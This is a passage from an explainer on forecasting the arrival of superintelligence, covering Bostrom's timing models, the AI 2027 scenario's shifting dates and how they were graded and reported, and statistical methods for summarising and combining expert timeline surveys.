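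His simplest model has two outcomes. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately with a probability *x* of disaster raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't offer it as an acceptable risk. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and he adds this kind of caution in later models.

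He also allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer, though the best delay is usually a few years at most. The longest delays make sense when safety improves fairly slowly but enough to be worth the wait, because very fast improvement makes a long wait unnecessary and very little improvement leaves nothing much to wait for. He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

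In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the AI is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. It makes sense to launch early if the AI keeps passing the tests and to wait if it keeps failing. Bostrom concludes that one should look for a policy that responds to evidence rather than a single best launch date. He adds in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch.

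In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström was 58 at the time and feared that AI might kill him before he reached 65. A commenter defending the paper on LessWrong replied that counting only existing people might be one part of a sensible moral view, but not the whole of it. Extinction would also prevent future people from ever being born, and Bostrom's old and new conclusions differ mainly because only the old one counts those people.

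The results also change if the launch can have intermediate outcomes. If superintelligence avoids disaster but never cures ageing, and people gain only 20 years, Bostrom's break-even risk falls from 97% to 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60). But with a small chance of the full cure, launching can increase life expectancy even at a higher risk. With a 50% risk of death, a 45% chance of 60 years and a 5% chance of 1,400 years, life expectancy is 27 + 70 = 97 years, more than twice the 40 years people have now.

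Bad futures that people survive are more important, and Bostrom leaves them out of his basic formula by assuming that life after a successful launch is worth living. Suppose there is a 5% chance that people live for 1,400 years in such misery that each year is half as bad as a normal year is good. That takes 0.05 × 1,400 × 0.5 = 35 years off the expected benefit, nearly as many years as people stand to lose by dying.

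The case for hurrying to launch superintelligence is strongest when the only alternative is dying at the usual age, but there may be other good alternatives. If weaker AI improved medicine enough to give people 400 more years, the break-even risk would fall to 71%, and people would have far more time to wait for a safer system. Bostrom similarly thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if ageing were about to slow by 90% anyway, since most people now alive could still expect to be alive then.

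### The comparison with religious millennialism

Some critics think the two-outcome view is a technical version of millennialism, the religious belief that a sudden transformation will soon end the present order and begin a perfect one, often after terrible destruction. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. He found that both groups were dissatisfied with the present world, expected a new one and hoped for better bodies, though Kurzweil and Moravec looked to machines and uploaded minds instead of resurrection.

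In "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats" (2008), the sociologist James Hughes discusses several Christian versions of millennialism. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns and sets up his kingdom, while postmillennialists expect people to build the kingdom through their own work. A similar difference separates people who expect AI to destroy the present order from those who expect steady progress to lead to abundance. Hughes thinks millennialism can push reluctant institutions to deal with real dangers, but that it also encourages errors, including fatalism, that people should watch for in themselves.

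The comparison helps explain why stories about AI so often pair paradise with destruction and put both just after the same date. Such stories are familiar and memorable, but they leave little room for a future in which AI cures some diseases, puts many people out of work and leads governments to argue about tax. The comparison may also explain why some people find the two-outcome view convincing before examining its premises.

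But much of the pairing of utopia and catastrophe has a simpler explanation. An AI that understood biology well enough to cure every disease could probably also design a terrible one, so people who expect very capable AI have good reason to think about both outcomes. Chow and colleagues connected the two using ordinary economics.

A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a forecast is false. People used apocalyptic language about nuclear weapons, which could destroy cities. A better argument is that predictions of an imminent end of the world have a terrible record, which is a reason to start out sceptical. But most of those predictions came from scripture or revelation, so the record of earlier AI forecasts, including Good's date of 1978, is more relevant, as is direct evidence about how fast AI is improving. If Kokotajlo is wrong about the date, it will be because AI research went more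 slowly than he expected, and his scenario's resemblance to scripture is not evidence about the speed of research.

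## What happens after a date is published

*AI 2027* was published with warnings about its date. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "sort of no". He suggested that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a four in five chance that events would go more slowly. Nine months later, newspapers were reporting that the team had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world.

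### The delay of January 2026

After Kokotajlo's group released a new forecasting model in December, a Guardian report said he was rolling back "his timeline for AI doom". The Irish Examiner also ran the report, as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) gave much the same account.

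The AI Futures Project replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists errors in the articles. Several wrongly implied that the team had once been confident that some milestone would be reached in 2027. Several also compared the old mode with a new median, which can make an unchanged forecast look delayed. For example, a journalist who quoted the invented forecaster's mode (2027) one year and median (2030) the next would report a three-year delay.

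The newspapers also mistook Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's, because the project's website showed the model's output with Lifland's settings by default. Lifland's median for AGI was then January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's. The team accepted some of the blame, since it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the default.

Inc's headline said that Kokotajlo had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. Even in the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't kill people until mid-2030.

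Still, there was a real delay to report. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030, or about two and a half years, so the newspapers had the direction right. His earlier history puts that change in proportion:

| When he gave the forecast | Median | Roughly how far ahead | What he was dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years | Human–machine parity |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | HLMI |
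| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years | Point of no return |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 years | AGI |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 5 years | AGI |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2½ years | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years | Intelligence explosion |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4½ years | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 years | TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 years | TED-AI |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | 2 years | TED-AI |

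Some of these figures are less certain than they look. Lifland, who compiled the history, inferred the top two from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040. The April 2026 date comes from subtracting the year and a half by which the AI Futures Project said its medians had moved, and the August date comes from a reader's comment on the project's blog. The event being forecast also changes from row to row. A point of no return can come well before AGI, so part of the drop from 2050 to 2030 within a single year may be due to the change of event.

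Even so, Kokotajlo's largest revision, of about forty years, came between 2018 and late 2020, when few people outside the field had heard of him. The revision that made the news was about two and a half years. Lifland's median also went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and he later moved it to 2035.

### Back to 2027

By November 2026 the team had reversed direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 "after all". They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

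The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They extrapolated from the new figure in several ways and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published in a hurry and said that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the conclusion.

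The press followed with articles such as *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), on the defence news site Defense One, whose headline says that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Someone who read only headlines would have seen catastrophe postponed in January and brought forward again in November. The underlying probabilities changed less dramatically. According to the reader's comment on the August update, Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%, and the team's new range starts at 35%. That is a large revision, but both the old and new figures leave the outcome uncertain.

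Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people revised their dates too quickly. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings on how far AI can automate AI research, then became less and less comfortable with the position he had endorsed in it. People with long timelines mostly doubt a later step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because they think that step needs data from fields where data are hard to collect. METR's report doesn't address that step, so it shouldn't change their minds about it. This argument bears on the forecast for TED-AI, the forecast that headlines about superintelligence depend on. Tadepalli also thinks that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. To the extent that it is, AI itself explains less of the speed-up, which also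 weakens the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the revisions were in the right direction but that many people should have made them months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a November conversation in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference wasn't huge and that a serious plan was needed at either probability.

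Much of the simultaneous shift among forecasters was a response to one report about one company, so it is less independent than it may look. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated.

### How the scenario has scored

Transition dates can't be graded before the transition, but *AI 2027* also contains many predictions about the years leading up to it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the story for each measurable prediction. Overall, they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace.

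The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion roughly four months late. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the expected pace by one of the team's curves, but at only 0.66 times by the curve the team had originally published, which contained an error.

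The total also depends on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures.

The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and found that events were moving at 70–90% of its speed. The largest quantitative miss was public attention to AI, which had hardly grown according to one survey. They also counted the passage for mid-2026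 as more of a miss, since China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort.

Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The team itself estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what it had predicted, and this is the measure closest to the scenario's central mechanism. A member of the team replied that revenue, which reflects what customers find useful, had since overtaken the forecast. Revenue was indeed above the forecast. Todd notes that the scenario puts the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

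Both points are fair, but neither settles how to weight the measures. If AI research speeds itself up sharply at the end, as the scenario claims, a low early figure is compatible with the scenario, but it is also what one would see if the scenario were wrong. The team has since changed its estimate of that speed-up more than any other part of its forecast, after METR looked inside one company.

### Who was too slow

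Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have predicted progress well.

He also graded his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

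The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. These are seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

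Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he guessed halfway between the earlier trend and the faster one that began in 2024, not knowing whether the faster one would last. He had also misread benchmarks, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. On a logarithmic scale, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

After eighteen months of fast progress, anyone who predicted it will look accurate, whether or not their reasoning was good. Todd's comparison is therefore better evidence that superforecasters were too cautious than that company leaders understand the future. Eighteen months of slow progress might reverse the ranking.

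Some published dates can't be used in such a comparison. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027", which has no conditions to check. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, calls this an odd lapse because Benaich is unusually strict with himself. He grades his predictions every year and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. By that rule he counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Benaich could probably find someone to support marking "AGI 2027" as right, since OpenAI's president already believes the company has reached AGI.

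In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates resembled those of non-experts, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed. Sarma and colleagues add that most such forecasts were informal, had vague targets, and went untracked.

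Armstrong and Sotala found that predicted dates move later as people approach them. Kokotajlo's record doesn't fit this pattern well. His median has gone from 52 years away to about two, a larger drop than the passage of time alone would produce, although it moved later for most of 2025. This makes his date less suspicious than one that is always twenty years away, but not necessarily correct.

### Why a good record on benchmarks doesn't confirm a date

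That forecasters have underestimated some AI progress does not necessarily mean the transition will come sooner than they say. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a famous mathematics problem to take about 30 years, and it seems to have taken less than two, so their estimate was too long by a factor of about 17. Researchers surveyed in late 2023 expected HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, in 24 years. Dividing that estimate by 17 gives a date in the spring of 2025, when HLMI did not arrive.

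The factor doesn't carry over because mathematics was unusually easy to speed up once AI became good at it. Answers are quick to check, so a model can practise on millions of problems. HLMI needs every ability, including the slowest to arrive. Suppose someone expects AI to prove great theorems in 2054 and to manage a long construction project in 2060. When AI proves the theorems in 2026 instead, the 2060 date may not need to move.

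But the date should probably move somewhat. If the forecaster misjudged theorems because they underestimated AI in general, the same mistake affects their forecast for the construction project. The evidence then points towards an earlier date but doesn't show how much earlier. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but they expected progress on FrontierMath to take years longer than it did. This suggests that they misjudged particular abilities rather than AI in general.

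Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short, precise questions and poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, so it is unclear whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

### What a date does to an audience

Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that a dated story would persuade people whom an abstract argument had not. Lifland told AXRP that readers find a scenario more pressing and real, and are more likely to finish it. This is his impression of his own work, though the size of the readership gives it some support.

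Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the larger concern. This answers critics who say that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's other problems. But the experiments compared headlines on different topics, so they can't show whether naming a year changes people's reactions.

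Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) came much closer to isolating the effect of the date. They gave about 2,400 American adults forecasts that advanced AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Reading a forecast led people to expect jobs to be automated somewhat sooner. It hardly changed their support for retraining programmes or a basic income, even when the forecast year was 2026.

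The study was about jobs, not extinction, and a short passage in a survey has much less influence than a long story that friends are arguing about. The result still counts against the idea that a near date moves people to act. A person can accept that something will happen in two years without knowing any better what to do about it. Dates may affect officials and investors differently, since both have budgets to allocate and officials' terms end in known years, but no experiment here tests that.

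### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because companies, investors and governments read it and react. Social scientists call this *reflexivity*.

Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as the standard case of a forecast that helps make itself come true. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. The semiconductor industry later built its planning roadmaps around the trend, and each company had to assume that its competitors would keep up. Moore himself said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts can attract money through fear as well as optimism. Fear of Japan attracted money to the Strategic Computing Initiative, but the money didn't make the forecast come true.

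AGI dates may be working this way now. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype makes investors feel they are running out of time to invest, so they commit money before they can judge the technology. This is plausible, and AI companies have raised enormous sums while predicting AGI soon. But his paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investors would have committed anyway based on the companies' revenue.

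A warning is meant to prevent what it forecasts. In the same post in which Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, they call for the industry to pause or slow down so that it doesn't arrive then. If governments did as they ask, 2027 would pass without one, and some people would conclude that the danger had never existed.

Something similar happened with the year 2000 problem. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned that they would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and the warning gained a reputation as a hoax. The sceptics had some evidence, since countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. Warnings that people heed are usually hard to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

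A forecast can be accurate even when publishing it changes the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it. Suppose superintelligence would arrive at the start of 2033 if nobody published a date, and that governments delay it by six months for every year the published date falls before 2040. Publishing "2033" causes three and a half years of delay, so superintelligence arrives in mid-2036. Publishing "2035" causes two and a half years of delay, so it arrives in mid-2035, as predicted.

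In practice, nobody knows how people will react to a forecast well enough to work out the self-consistent date. Someone giving a warning also has no reason to prefer that date, because they care more about improving the outcome than about being accurate. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, which keeps its hopes about policy out of its estimate of the technology. But if someone did slow development, nobody could ever grade the forecast, although they could still check the predictions that came due before the slowdown.

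### When the year passes

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and he may be right. If he is wrong, the title of his scenario, *AI 2027*, will make the error obvious once the year ends. Yudkowsky complained that the title put at risk the credibility of people who had not chosen it.

How much AGI's absence by a given date should count against a forecaster depends on how likely they thought it was. The invented forecaster at the end of 2025 gave AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so they thought its absence by then was more than three times as likely as its arrival. Learning only that AGI hadn't arrived would still move their median by more than two years, from 2030 to early 2033, because they would have to rescale the remaining 77% of their probability to 100%.

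The end of 2028 will be a better test, because Kokotajlo and Erdil give different probabilities of an intelligence explosion by then. Kokotajlo says only that the chance is above half, so this example uses 60% for him and 20% for Erdil. Someone who now trusts them equally should give Kokotajlo's view a weight of about one third if there is no explosion (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.8)) and three quarters if there is one. Neither result would rule out either view. Erdil can be scored sooner, because he has also said what he expects during 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

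Most of the public won't do this arithmetic, and research on natural disasters gives mixed evidence about how people react to false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that parts of the United States with a false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher had 12–29% more tornado deaths, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter. But *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), which surveyed residents of the Carolina coast after two hurricane evacuations in one summer, found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time.

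Neither case is much like AI forecasting. People who live with tornadoes hear many warnings from one source and can learn how reliable it is, whereas AI forecasts come from many people who disagree. The public may treat these forecasters as one source anyway, and then a failed forecast of 2027 would discredit someone who had said 2035 all along.

British funding for AI shrank sharply after the mathematician James Lighthill told the government's Science Research Council in 1973 that the field had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised. If a similar disappointment had come in 2027, it might have reduced funding for safety research as well as for AI. AI companies already earn more than $100 billion a year, so a missed date now seems much less likely to stop AI development than to weaken the case for caution.

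*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the best-known account of what believers do when a prediction fails. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who expected a flood to destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers to rescue her followers. When neither came, according to the book, the group believed more firmly and began to seek converts. People have used the story ever since to predict how any movement that sets a date will behave.

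*When Prophecy Fails* now looks unreliable. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives and found that the group in the study had sought converts well before the date and quickly dissolved afterwards, with Martin recanting. He also found that the researchers had interfered heavily in the group. Some movements may still become more committed after a failed prediction, but the most famous example is no longer good evidence that they do.

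Unlike the group in the book, *AI 2027* has so far moved its dates later when progress was slower than expected, in 2025, and earlier when it was faster than expected, in 2026, and has published the reasons each time. Critics may fairly ask whether a forecast that moves so often can guide a decision that takes years to carry out. Mowshowitz recommends plans that hold up whether or not transformative AI arrives in 2027. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and leaves nothing to fall back on in 2028. A safety group that spent all its savings by December 2027 would be making the second mistake. If the forecast proved wrong, the group would have no staff just as everyone else concluded that there had been nothing to worry about.

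## How to state uncertainty about the date

In early 2026, when newspapers were reporting that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for the end of the world to a later date, his full probability distribution for TED-AI (AI that matches top human experts) was public. Toby Ord reproduced it in the essay that compares AGI to a cloud. The most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

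Kokotajlo has since moved these dates earlier, but most AI timelines have roughly the same *skewed* shape, rising quickly to a peak and then falling slowly over decades. TED-AI can't arrive in the past, so it can't come much earlier than a forecaster with a near date expects, but there is no limit to how late it could arrive.

### What one number leaves out

Someone who quoted only Kokotajlo's mode would have said 2028, although he thought there was a 73% chance that 2028 would end without TED-AI. The mode can also move when little else does. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update noticed that Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, while his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had hardly changed. His median had moved about half a year earlier since April, so a journalist could have cited the mode to report a delay or the median to report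 an acceleration.

The median is steadier, but people misunderstand it. Ord points out that almost everyone would take "four years" to mean something like three to five years. But Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that TED-AI was less than a year away and a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away.

The mean is a poor summary of forecast dates, because a few very late dates can dominate it. The survey behind the expert dates in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* let respondents pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median year for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040, and the mean was 2081. The gap was much larger in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor. A few of them must have entered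 enormous numbers, because the median reply was 70 years and the mean, in Adamczewski's tabulation, was about 784,000.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term:

| When TED-AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

These four numbers are much more useful to a government than "2030". A government can see from them that TED-AI is more likely to arrive in the next term than in any other, but will probably not arrive that soon. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding that the forecaster has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six terms away. He thinks this conclusion understates what the forecaster knows but is still a better summary than "four years".

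Most people won't study a table. One reader of the essay wanted something to tell friends who aren't used to statistics. Another suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, much as American universities publish a range of test scores for admitted students. The first reader doubted that three numbers would be less confusing than two.

### Why a story of likely steps comes out early

Repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next is an obvious way to write a scenario, but it tends to produce a story that moves too fast when the distributions are skewed.

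Suppose AI has to pass through three stages, one after another, and that the length of each is independent of the others. Each stage has a median length of one year and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of its length follows a bell curve. If that bell curve has a standard deviation σ of 0.8, a stage takes between about 0.45 and 2.2 years two-thirds of the time. The most likely length of a stage is e^(−σ²), or e^(−0.64), which is about 0.53 years. A writer who gives every stage its most likely length will finish the story in 3 × 0.53 ≈ 1.6 years. Here is how that compares with other ways of adding up the stages:

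| Measure | Years |
|---|---|
| Sum of the three modes | 1.6 |
| Mode of the total | 2.8 |
| Sum of the three medians | 3.0 |
| Median of the total | 3.6 |
| Mean of the total | 4.1 |

The chance that all three stages will be over within 1.6 years is only about 4%. A quick stage can beat its median by less than a year, but a slow one can easily exceed it by two or three. The chance that at least one of the three takes more than two years is 47%.

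The result depends partly on the stages being independent. If one cause, such as the supply of chips, made all three stages fast or slow together, the most likely total would be 1.6 years, but the median would be 3. The stages of AI development are probably partly linked, so a story built this way would still give too early a date.

The same arithmetic affects computer models. The AI Futures Project gets a distribution from its model by running it many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges it considers plausible (a Monte Carlo simulation). It can also run the model once with every input at its median. In the example above, this single run gives 3 years, although the median outcome is 3.6. The project warns that the two results sometimes differ significantly.

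Choosing the most likely event at each step can also make a scenario too slow. A breakthrough with a 5% chance of happening each month is never the most likely outcome for that month, so the writer never includes it, yet it has an 84% chance of happening within three years. *AI 2027* mixes two methods for this reason. One of its writers explained in a forum discussion that they mostly chose what felt most likely at each point but also included some individually improbable advances, because they did not expect a future without surprises. Adding a standard allowance for skew is therefore not enough to correct the scenario's dates.

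### How the question changes the answer

Few people have a complete probability distribution in their heads. Surveys usually collect three points and fit a curve to them, and the framing of the questions greatly affects the result.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half of the respondents three probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods and asked for the probability that the milestone would be reached within each. The two questions are equivalent, in the sense that anyone with a settled distribution could answer both from the same curve. These are the median replies for HLMI:

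| Probability of HLMI | Replies from people asked for a number of years | Replies from people asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | Not asked | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | More than 40 years |

Researchers who were asked to name a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who were asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance in that time, and a 50% chance within 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the individual answers and got 50% dates 17 and 34 years away, respectively. The 2047 date that most people quote from this survey combines the two groups' answers with equal weight, so it lies between two noticeably different forecasts.

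The effect also appeared in earlier surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports it for every question about dates in the 2016 survey. In a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), timelines were 57% shorter when respondents were asked for years. That analysis also looked at respondents' backgrounds, but only the framing of the question significantly predicted how long a person's timeline was.

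The reason is less clear. One guess is that people asked for the year with a 50% chance start by imagining that the machines arrive, while people asked for a probability for 2033 start from a world much like the present one. Respondents may also take the periods offered as a hint about what the researchers consider reasonable. There is no good evidence about which version is more accurate, so averaging them is a compromise, and a reader should at least check which version produced a date. The survey that gave 2040, for example, asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates.

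Sometimes a survey reports probabilities it did not ask for. An early round of the LEAP panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, asked what share of panelists would eventually pick each description, and reported the answers as probabilities. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected to this. A panelist who is certain that a quarter of colleagues will choose "rapid" may still think that rapid progress has almost no chance of happening, rather than a 25% chance. The institute corrected the wording, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

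### Combining many forecasts

A survey with a thousand respondents has a thousand distributions, and somebody has to turn them into one. The two simplest methods are to take the mean or the median of the probabilities for each year. Here are three invented experts:

| | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 95% |
| Expert B | 10% | 90% |
| Expert C | 5% | 40% |
| Mean | 25% | 75% |
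| Median | 10% | 90% |

The median probability of AGI by 2040 is lower than the mean, and the median for 2080 is higher. The median therefore makes the group look more confident that AGI will come between those years, because it doesn't reflect how far the other two experts' estimates are from Expert B's. Adamczewski found this pattern in all the milestones he compared in the 2023 survey.

The median and mean of experts' estimates can differ widely. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience in 2024. The median answer was 1%, but the mean was 12% because a minority thought it quite likely.

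Grace and colleagues used the mean to combine individual forecasts, while Adamczewski uses the median and also merges the HLMI replies with those about full automation of labor. He gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Grace and colleagues' curve for HLMI alone reaches the same levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. Adamczewski says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. He chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

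The mean suits someone deciding what to believe without knowing which expert to trust, because it is the probability they would get, on average, by picking an expert at random. The median better describes a typical respondent when most answers are similar. On full automation of labor by the end of this century, many respondents gave probabilities near zero and many others gave probabilities near 100%, so neither the mean nor the median describes either group.

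Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two experts say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%, and if the first expert says 0.1% instead, the mean only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This makes sense if the expert who said 0.1% has really distinguished a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-hundred chance. But a single answer of 0% makes the group's result 0%, and so many people in the survey gave answers at or near 0% and 100% that Adamczewski couldn't use the method without first altering their answers.

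The choice of curve matters less. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's three answers with a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through all three points. In one bad case, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski's more flexible curves pass through every point, but using them hardly changes the overall results.

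His advice on reporting matters more than any of these technical choices. In a single sentence about the survey, he would say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. With more room, he would add how much they disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

### "Never" and other conditions

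LEAP's experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, but this was their answer to a conditional question. They first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median was 80%. Then they said when they would expect this *if* it happened at all before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 gives the overall probabilities:

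| By the year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

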